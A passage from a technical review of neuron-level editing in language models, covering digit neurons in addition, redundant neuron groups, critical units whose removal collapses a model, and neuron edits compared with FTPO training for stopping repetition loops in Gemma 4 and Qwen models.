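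3. To change a final 6 into a 7, they zeroed the 50 highest-ranked neurons for 6, then set the 50 highest-ranked neurons for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7.

Zeroing all 320 neurons reduced the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random ones left it at 92.1%. The first step had therefore found neurons that the model needs for addition.

The third step changed the model's answer for 120 + 16 from 136 to 137. Such edits succeeded 81.4% of the time for the last digit, averaged over all 90 pairs of different digits, and 68.1% of the time for the tens digit. The paper describes this as control with 50 neurons, but each edit can involve up to 100 because it uses one list of neurons for the old digit and another for the new one.

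Success depended heavily on the pair of digits. Changing a final 1 to a 2 worked 98.7% of the time, but changing a 9 to a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. Most of the worst results were for digits four or five apart, and 4 was the hardest digit to produce. Du and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the model represents numbers, possibly along a helix, but they didn't test the idea.

Many neurons must appear on the lists for more than one digit, because the ten lists of 50 have 500 places and only 320 neurons are available to fill them. Zeroing the neurons for one digit also slightly lowered accuracy on sums ending in other digits, which Du and colleagues attribute to superposition.

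Some of the neurons nevertheless have a recognisable speciality. L28/N10436 is one of the neurons that Du and colleagues used to produce a final 7, and Arora and colleagues found it by a different method in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later version of the model. They computed RelP scores on 10,000 sums. In 99% of comparisons between a random sum ending in 7 and a random sum ending in another digit, the neuron's score was higher for the sum ending in 7. As a check, they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which don't help with adding decimal digits, and found none that did so reliably.

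The method cannot yet correct a model's arithmetic. The experimenters had to know the last digit of the right answer to decide which neurons to zero. A permanent edit would presumably also disturb sums that end in other digits.

Changing these neurons might also affect more than sums. The automatic description of L28/N10436 mentions years such as 2017 in texts about American presidents. According to Shilov and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. An engineer who edits such neurons to change a sum should therefore also check the model's answers about dates.

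## Neurons that can replace one another

Changing the State neurons in the Dallas question did not change Llama's answer, "Austin", possibly because other neurons carried the same information. Shilov and colleagues, at Goodfire, have since found groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose members can replace one another. Editing one such neuron may not change the answer, even though the neuron helps to produce it.

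### Finding groups without choosing a task

Most of the studies so far began with a behaviour and looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues worked the other way round. They ran the model on ten million passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 from sources such as program code and quizzes, and looked for neurons that kept mattering together. The search had three steps:

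1. **Attribution.** For each passage, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by the absolute value of gradient times activation, with the log-probability of the model's top prediction as the target. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. **Co-occurrence graph.** They counted how often each pair of neurons made the list for the same passage. They linked a pair if this happened at least five times and the count was at least eight standard deviations above what chance would give.
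3. **Community detection.** An algorithm called Leiden divided the graph into groups ("communities") whose members have strong links with one another. A resolution setting controls the size of the groups, and the researchers pooled the results of six settings.

The second step corrects for how often each neuron is listed. Suppose two neurons are each listed for 1% of ten million passages. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together 1,300 times, the count is more than nine standard deviations above what chance predicts, so the method links them.

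The researchers left out the last two layers, where attributions were less concentrated in a few neurons, and set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared on the list for more than 20% of passages. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons. To check the attribution step, they looked for the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found for addition and calendar questions. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

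### Measuring the change with KL divergence

To measure what a group does, Shilov and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after an edit. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t)·ln(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit, q(t) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the edit changes nothing, KL is 0. If the model gave two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the edit and gives each 0.5 afterwards, KL is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the model was certain of one token before the edit, KL is −ln q(t) for that token. A KL of 0.7 then means that the token's probability has fallen to about 0.5, and a KL of 5 that it has fallen below 1%.

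Each group had to pass three tests on new passages, all by zero ablation at the last token:

- **Necessity.** Zeroing the group must change the prediction a lot (KL of at least 0.7).
- **Sufficiency.** Zeroing every other MLP neuron in the group's layers, except the always-on ones, must change it little (KL of at most 0.2).
- **Layer necessity.** Zeroing the group as well must change it a lot (at least 0.7).

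Without the third test, any group would look sufficient in layers that the model didn't need for that prediction. A group could also pass using only some of its layers.

### Six neurons after "an"

After the article "an", one group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel sound. The neurons are in six different layers, ranging from layer 2 to layer 14. Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total, four of which are always on. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 passages ending in "an". They chose the passages without checking whether the group mattered for them.

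| Neurons zeroed in the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Six random neurons | near 0 |
| The six neurons in the group | 4.99 |
| All except the always-on four | 3.15 |
| All except the group and the always-on four | 0.053 |

Removing the group changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". In some passages the prediction stayed the same, such as "example" after "to give you an", presumably because the phrase is common enough for other parts of the model to complete it.

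Oddly, zeroing the six neurons did more damage than zeroing nearly all the neurons in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote words that begin with consonants, and the six must outweigh them.

Shilov and colleagues then tested every combination of the six on 100 passages for which the group had passed the tests. In every combination test, they kept all other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero, except the four always-on neurons. The results therefore show how well the six can replace one another in a heavily edited model, but they don't directly show what removing one neuron does to the intact model.

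| Group members zeroed | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14/N11888 and L5/N3846 | 0.65 |
| Those two and L12/N14182 | 2.20 |
| All except L14/N11888 | 0.68 |
| All except L14/N11888 and L5/N3846 | 0.07 |
| All except L5/N3846 and L12/N14182 | about 0.2 |
| All six | 4.56 |

L14/N11888 is the strongest member of the group. By itself, it lowers KL from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. An engineer who removed the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

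Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the votes have unequal weight. It can happen without any neuron changing its output when another is removed. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the lead of the right word, while the rest of the model subtracts 4. The lead is then 8, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.9997. Zeroing one neuron lowers the lead to 6 but the probability only to 0.998. Zeroing four lowers the probability to 0.5, and zeroing all six lowers it to 0.02. Each remaining neuron contributes the same amount throughout, but the first few losses barely change the probability because the lead is still large.

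The weak effects of zeroing BERT's knowledge neurons could have the same cause. One way to test this is to zero larger and larger groups of neurons that score high for a fact and see whether the effect suddenly grows.

### One neuron that a group cannot lose

The neurons in other groups are much less able to replace one another. A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicted "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicted "location". In the same kind of subset test as before, removing L23/N6134 alone raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six neurons couldn't make up for its loss.

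The two groups would look alike in a list of communities. Only the subset tests show that one group can lose any member and still work, while the other depends on a single neuron.

### Different neurons that produce the same edit

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied redundancy by asking how many neurons it takes to change an answer. Yavuz started with an example from Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. The example doesn't show whether the edit needed all 18.

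Yavuz used similar two-step questions in three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In the *Lion King* question, the model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with the ones they had on a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test them all.

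Editing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Editing 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that worked ranged from one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked on their own.

These neurons are interchangeable in a different sense from the ones for "an", where several subsets can each keep the prediction in place. In Yavuz's questions, several subsets can each overturn the prediction, so an editor can choose the one with the fewest side effects. This kind of interchangeability may also explain why the two attribution methods in the refusal study by Eswar and colleagues both worked although they mostly picked different rows.

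Separate subsets were more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. That makes sense if a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at one model's results.

The effects on the logits were also close to additive. On average, a subset had about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and few pairs of neurons departed much from this pattern. This fits the voting account, though the result comes from different models than the one with the "an" group.

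### When later layers respond

Neurons in later layers receive the edited residual stream, so their outputs can change too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out an attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer partly compensated by increasing its effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is already at work before the edit. They had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the strength λ of these core neurons' signal. At λ = 1 the model is unedited, at λ = 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the opposite statement. They found that a later unit's contribution E to the right verdict was roughly a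 straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. If γ is negative, the unit is a "counterweight" that opposes the core. For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 in the unedited model, so it pushes against the right verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. Removing the core's signal therefore also removes an opposition of 3, which makes the loss look smaller than it is.

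The researchers fitted each line at three values of λ and used it to predict the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the unit's range. Of 81 later units that could receive the core's signal, 52 were counterweights and 16 pushed in the same direction as the core. The researchers had picked these units because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other units.

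Counterweights weaken an edit but don't block it. Their response is proportional to the edit's strength, at least for λ between −1 and 1, so a stronger edit still has a stronger effect.

### How much the groups explain

The three tests found at least one working group for 10.3% of new passages, but the criterion was lenient because a group had to account for the contribution of only one layer. A group did so in at least four layers for 8.7% of passages, and in at least twelve for 3.3%.

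Some groups pass the tests by chance. In a smaller run on one million passages, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups within each layer and repeated the tests. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of passages, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. This was a fairly demanding baseline because the shuffled groups consisted of neurons that had already scored highly. The real groups still left most passages uncovered, and the researchers note that a behaviour may depend on a few neurons even if the search missed them.

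It can miss them partly because it looks only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions, and the search cannot connect them with the neurons that complete the sum. This restriction also matters for editing, because the tests changed the "an" group at only one position, whereas a permanent edit would act at every token of every text. The search also places each neuron in only one group at any one resolution, though a neuron may well take part in several.

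The known groups also cover a narrow range of behaviours. A language model classified 42.3% of the groups at one resolution as completing common phrases, 19.5% as suppressing particular words, and only 3.7% as performing retrieval or computation. None of the eight classes resembles toxicity or personality, so the amount of redundancy among the neurons edited for those traits, described in earlier sections, is still unknown.

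The tests also rely on zeroing, which can be misleading. In another experiment, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, and the right answer's lead on questions about capitals fell by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing had removed a constant that the model relied on, not information about a particular capital. The "an" group looks more specific, because 99.7% of the passages on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an", but Shilov and colleagues did not test it with activations from other text.

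### Units whose loss disables a model

Some units affect almost everything a model does. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for them in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise 100 times to each model's representation of a 30-token Wikipedia text and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they zeroed one more unit at a time, in ranked order, until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 units. The table shows perplexity on a larger set of Wikipedia text.

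| Model | Units zeroed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The abstract attributes a perplexity increase of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that increase occurred in Gemma 7B. The larger model was still severely damaged. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and the edited Llama models did worse. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

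In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 after the first unit was removed, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama 3.2 1B. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5. Zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.59 million. These jumps are far too abrupt for the simple voting account, in which removing each neuron has about the same effect.

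*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in models that process both images and text. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

However, the critical units in Qin's study are probably not neurons in the sense of the first section. Most belong to "down_proj", the output matrix, and appear to be coordinates of the block's output. The team's figures also imply about 226 million units in Llama 3 8B, far more than the model's 458,752 MLP neurons.

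The comparison with "gate_proj" and "up_proj", the matrices that hold w_gate and w_in, is more relevant to neuron edits because zeroing a neuron's output from either matrix silences the neuron. Zeroing the ten highest-ranked of these units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3B version. The appendix gives the same figures as results for random units, apparently by mistake. Silencing a few ordinary neurons can therefore seriously harm a model, though the harm is far short of a complete collapse.

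The damage also depended on the strength of the edit. When Qin and colleagues halved the activations of the critical units in Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity rose only from 5.5 to 6.1, but cutting them to 30% raised it to 2,194. Inverting the activations raised it to 25.8, far less than zeroing them did, so their size seems to matter more than their sign.

### Testing groups and checking for critical units

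A neuron may matter even if zeroing it alone does nothing, so the next step is to zero it together with the other high-scoring neurons. Six candidates have 64 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. A shortcut for larger groups is to remove each neuron from the full group in turn, then keep each neuron on its own. For the "an" group this takes 12 runs, enough to show that L14/N11888 is strong and that the group still works without it. Measuring differences between logits also helps, because probabilities barely change when the model is confident. Inverting a neuron subtracts twice its contribution, which is one reason inversion can work where zeroing doesn't, as the next section shows.

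Replacing the neuron's activations with those from other prompts is a useful second test. If zeroing changes the answer but replacement doesn't, the neuron probably supplies a constant, and editing it is likely to affect much of the model's other behavior.

The check for critical units has to use the finished edit, with all its neurons at their final coefficients. Tests of single neurons would have missed the collapse in Llama 3.2 1B, and a test at half strength would have missed the one in Llama 3.3 70B. Measuring perplexity on a few pages of ordinary text is enough to detect damage that severe, but it could easily miss the loss of a neuron like L23/N6134. The check should therefore also include prompts that require the model to repeat a name it has just read.

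## Stopping repetition loops in Gemma 4

When a user asks Google's Gemma 4 E2B to list all 88 modern constellations, it sometimes starts a normal list and then repeats one name, such as Scorpius, line after line. Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI tried to stop such loops in four Gemma 4 models by editing a small part of each. They evaluated their own edits, but they used held-out prompts, random controls and a comparison with training. Few of the earlier studies combined all three.

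They wrote eight prompts that ask for lists, including the constellations, the episodes of the TV series *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the original 151 Pokémon and the US presidents. They ran each prompt with eight different random seeds, both with the model's thinking mode on (so that it reasons in writing before it answers) and with it off. This gave 128 answers per model, of which 10 to 14 contained loops. All the loops came from the prompts about the constellations and the two TV series. In the worst case, seven of eight answers looped.

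A program counted two kinds of loop. In a tight loop, the model repeats the exact same sequence of tokens. In a list collapse, at least four consecutive entries are the same apart from their numbering. To check the program, people reviewed 81 answers without seeing its results and found repetition in 44. The program had caught 36 of these and wrongly flagged five others, so the counts below are approximate.

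### Why not penalise repetition?

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which adjusts the logits while the model writes. If a token has already appeared, the penalty divides its logit by a fixed number when the logit is positive and multiplies it by that number when it is negative. This can make the model choose a wrong token. If the right next token has appeared before and has a logit of 13, and an unused wrong token has a logit of 11, a penalty of 1.3 lowers the 13 to 10, so the wrong token now has the higher logit.

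This is a problem for computer programs, which have to reuse the same names. Lazaridis and colleagues had Gemma 4 E4B write a long program in Rust 30 times at each of three penalty settings. They found no corrupted code with the penalty off or set to 1.15. With a penalty of 1.3, 22 of the 30 answers ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invalid code or invented names, such as "writable!". The larger 31B model wrote clean code at all three settings. The test used only one prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may still cause errors on other prompts.

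### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui had already looked for neurons that cause loops in *Repetition Neurons* (2024). They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small language models and ranked neurons by how much their average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. In 100 new texts, they then zeroed the top neurons once each text had begun to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than zeroing random neurons.

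Hiraoka and Inui also added 1 to the neurons' activations while the models generated texts that had originally contained no repetition. Many of the texts became repetitive. Shifting random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

The repetition neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second peak in the middle layers. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found that zeroing late and middle repetition neurons has very different side effects. Llama 3.1 8B was given ten labelled examples and asked to label a new one, for instance by recognising that "XHXH" repeats a pair of letters. Zeroing 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetitive writing by up to 40%, but the share of patterns the model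 recognised fell by 38 to 68 percentage points. Zeroing 250 in the middle fifth lowered that share by at most 7 points and still reduced repetition. The late edit also sharply reduced translation quality, while the middle edit barely changed it.

The late neurons evidently help the model to copy patterns from its prompt, which is useful as well as a cause of loops. Three of the four Gemma edits are in or near the middle layers. (The fourth, in the 26B model, is about 70% of the way through.)

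### From a captured loop to an edit

Lazaridis and colleagues started from a captured loop instead of average activations. They zeroed the output of each attention and MLP block in turn and measured how far the probability of the repeated token fell. In the promising layers, they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, the score described in the first section. They then edited the top-ranked neurons and generated complete answers to see whether loops still formed.

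The last step was essential in E2B. In one constellation loop, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP block in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and zeroing the blocks in layers 14 and 15 had even larger effects. But zeroing neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation. The researchers tried every layer from 8 to 20, and only edits to layer 10 reliably stopped the loops without lowering benchmark scores. Hase and colleagues had likewise found that locating a fact in a model is a poor guide to where to edit it.

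Zeroing L10/N3513, the best neuron in layer 10, changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. The researchers infer that the neuron has a tiny effect at any one position, which builds up over hundreds of tokens. That may be right, but the measurement doesn't show it. The probability of "Scor" was 0.99997, so even reducing the token's lead by a whole logit would lower its probability by only 0.00005.

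The table shows the selected edits and the number of loops in 128 answers to the prompts used to choose them.

| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | L10/N3513 × −0.8 and L12/N3838 × 3 | 13 | 0 |
| E4B | Three neurons in layer 18 zeroed | 14 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons in layer 36 zeroed | 14 | 1 |
| 26B | Three experts in layers 21 and 22 zeroed | 10 | 3 |

The 31B edit is so large because different lists depend on different neurons. The model often got stuck on "The Message" when listing *Firefly* episodes and on "The Detail" when listing episodes of *The Wire*. With thinking on, it looped in 13 of 64 answers. Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both lists still left 9 to 11 loops. Zeroing the top 1,000 for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire* left none. These two sets of neurons overlap by 38, so the edit zeroes 1,062 in total. If each list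 depends on its own neurons, an edit chosen using two lists may not work on a third.

The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has one shared MLP block and 128 small ones called experts, and a router picks eight experts for each token. Zeroing 100 neurons in the shared block lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 34 percentage points, so the researchers looked for experts that were specific to loops. In one captured answer, the router had picked each of three experts for less than 6% of tokens before the loop and for more than 60% during it. The edit sets the output of these three experts to zero on every text. Each expert contains 704 neurons, so the edit disables 2,112 neurons in total.

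### Why inversion worked where zeroing didn't

In E2B, zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported the loop reduced the loops from 13 to four. In the remaining four, the model got stuck on various constellations. Multiplying the output weights of L10/N3513 alone by −1 removed all 13.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the repeated name leads the correct next name by 3 logits, and the neuron supplies 2 of them. Zeroing the neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the model still repeats itself. Inverting the neuron removes those 2 logits and subtracts another 2, which puts the correct name ahead by 1. With a coefficient of −0.8, the correct name leads by 0.6. In the real model, the neuron acts through many later layers, so its effects don't add up this simply. The researchers similarly explain that other neurons in layer 10 can still lead the model into the loop after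 zeroing, while an inverted neuron pushes against it.

Inversion also does more damage, because it reverses the neuron's output wherever the neuron is active. With a coefficient of −1, the score on an instruction-following test fell by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers then changed the coefficient to −0.8 and tripled the output weights of L12/N3838, a neuron that counteracts the loop. There were still no loops, and the largest loss on any valid benchmark was 0.74 points.

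### New prompts and new seeds

The one-neuron edit in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reduced loops from 13 to 0 in 128 answers on the prompts used to choose it. On held-out prompts and seeds, loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers. The edit stopped five loops and caused three new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It also reduced the number of answers that ended on their own from 90 to 81. Editing this neuron therefore seems to prevent loops mainly on the prompts used to choose it.

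The four selected edits did better. Lazaridis and colleagues chose them before running the held-out test, which used six prompts and eight new seeds in both thinking modes. They also made five random edits per model, with the same layers, number of units and operations. The last column is the average over those five, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unedited | Selected edit | Random edits |
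|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| All (of 384) | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

Loops fell by 74% on the held-out prompts, compared with 88% (from 51 to 6) on the prompts used to choose the edits. Most of the reduction came from E4B and 31B. The evidence for E2B is weaker because it had only six loops before the edits.

The choice of units clearly mattered in E4B, where the selected edit beat all five random ones in both thinking modes. The selected edit also beat all five in 31B with thinking on and in E2B with thinking off. With thinking off, 31B had no held-out loops to prevent. In 26B, removing the three selected experts worked no better than removing random ones, even though the selected experts were far more active during the captured loop. Random edits also seem to have prevented some loops in every model, although part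 of that reduction may be chance.

The test shows that the edits work with new wordings and seeds, but not whether they work on new lists. Four of the six prompts were rewordings of earlier ones, and the other two asked for new lists, the US states and the chemical elements. All 46 loops came from the rewordings. The new lists caused no loops before or after the edits. Allowing for the small number of prompts, the researchers estimated that the overall reduction was plausibly between 1.8 and 18 percentage points.

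### Rankings that change from loop to loop

The rankings used to find the neurons varied widely from loop to loop. Lazaridis and colleagues captured six loops in each of E4B and 31B and ranked the neurons in the edited layer for each loop. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Even for loops from the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. The lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B.

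The choice of layer was unstable too. According to the study's summary of its search, the researchers edited the layer with the largest effect in both E4B and 31B. But in the six captured loops, the layer with the largest effect was never the edited one in either model.

Although the ranking is unreliable, editing three neurons from it removed 16 of E4B's 18 held-out loops. This may be because several sets of neurons can stop the same loop, as in Yavuz's experiments in the previous section, so different rankings could each contain useful candidates. Testing edits chosen from each captured loop would help settle this. Either way, the evidence for the E4B edit comes from the full answers and the random controls.

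### Answers that stop looping but don't finish

A list without a loop may still be incomplete. With thinking on, the unedited E2B never looped on the held-out prompts. The edited model looped once, and its answers contained an average of 13 fewer distinct entries. Only 33 of its 48 answers ended by themselves, compared with 44 before the edit. Random edits did much less harm. About 42 of 48 answers ended by themselves, and they contained about eight more entries on average than answers from the selected edit.

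The losses were in the longer lists of elements and Pokémon. With thinking off, the same edit removed all six loops, and the lists stayed almost as long. An engineer could reasonably use the edit only when thinking is off.

This damage hardly showed up on general benchmarks. On three tests that weren't used to choose the edits, none of the four models' scores changed by a statistically detectable amount. But none of the tests required a long list, and each had only 500 questions, so a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

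Another problem appeared when the larger models were allowed to write more. They often wrote thousands of tokens questioning their own answers, with remarks such as "I must be hallucinating". Lazaridis and colleagues saw this on the three prompts that cause loops, with thinking on, when they raised the limit from about 1,500 tokens to 4,000 and then 8,000. The table shows the outcomes of 48 answers, with and without a repetition penalty of 1.15.

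| Model | Treatment | Looped | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Edit | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B | Penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B | Both | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Edit | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B | Penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B | Both | 7 | 19 | 20 |

(The last row leaves out two answers that the program flagged as loops but that ended by themselves.)

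In both models, the edit led to fewer loops but also fewer finished answers. The models presumably cannot produce all the episode titles even without the loop. The 31B edit also made the model worse at a list it could already complete. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the unedited model listed all 88 constellations in five of eight answers, and the edited model in only one.

The penalty alone led to more finished answers than the edit alone, which somewhat weakens the case for avoiding penalties. For the two larger models, a mild penalty seems the better first choice, perhaps combined with the edit. The smaller models, E2B and E4B, don't need a penalty, since each finished at least 46 of 48 long answers with or without the edit. The edited E4B also passed the Rust test.

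### Training against the first repeated token

Developers can also train a model not to loop. *Antislop* (2025) introduced Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to make models use fewer overworked phrases. Like DPO, it trains on preferred and rejected text, but each example concerns only the next token at one position. It has one rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. The main part of the loss is

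L = Σ w_c·ln(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

where the sums run over the alternatives c, Δ_c is the alternative's logit minus the rejected token's logit, w_c is a weight, and m is the desired margin. If m = 2, an alternative that trails by 1 adds a loss of 3.05 (before weighting), while one that leads by 5 adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes hard until the alternative is ahead by the margin and then nearly stops. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits, with a stricter penalty for tokens that are neither rejected nor preferred.

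Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) applies FTPO to repetition loops. A program generates answers, finds those that repeat, and marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected. The alternatives are up to 20 other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that point. Liquid AI reports that this cut looping in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% of answers to 1%. It also warns that training for too long tends to degrade the model and can create new loops.

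Lazaridis and colleagues compared FTPO with an edit that inverted 100 neurons in layer 12 of the same model. They tested both on 400 prompts that they had not used for training or for choosing the edit. They counted loops with Liquid AI's detector, which catches longer repeated passages, and with their own.

| Treatment of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops (Liquid AI's detector) | Loops (own detector) | School mathematics |
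|---|---|---|---|
| None | 181 | 74 | 88.2% |
| 100 neurons inverted | 104 | 42 | 95.2% |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8% |
| FTPO, full epoch | 26 | 23 | 15.4% |

FTPO removed loops far more thoroughly than the neuron edit by either count. The neuron edit stopped 111 of the 181 loops but caused 34 new ones. Without early stopping, however, the same FTPO training destroyed most of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems (last row).

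The difference is smaller if one counts only finished answers. Of the 181 answers that had looped, 68 ended by themselves after FTPO, and the other 113 reached the 4,000-token limit. Of the 111 that stopped looping after the neuron edit, 57 ended by themselves. Some unfinished answers may have been making progress when they reached the limit, but others may have been endless self-correction like that of the larger Gemma models.

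On Gemma 4 E4B, the ranking reversed. FTPO left the number of held-out loops at 18 of 96, stopping four and causing four new ones, while the three-neuron edit cut it to two. FTPO had only 2,076 training examples, compared with 10,777 for Qwen. Liquid AI's prompts are mostly difficult reasoning problems, which may rarely make E4B loop. The researchers had chosen the neuron edit, however, using earlier wordings of the lists in the test. A fairer comparison would train FTPO on loops from those lists.
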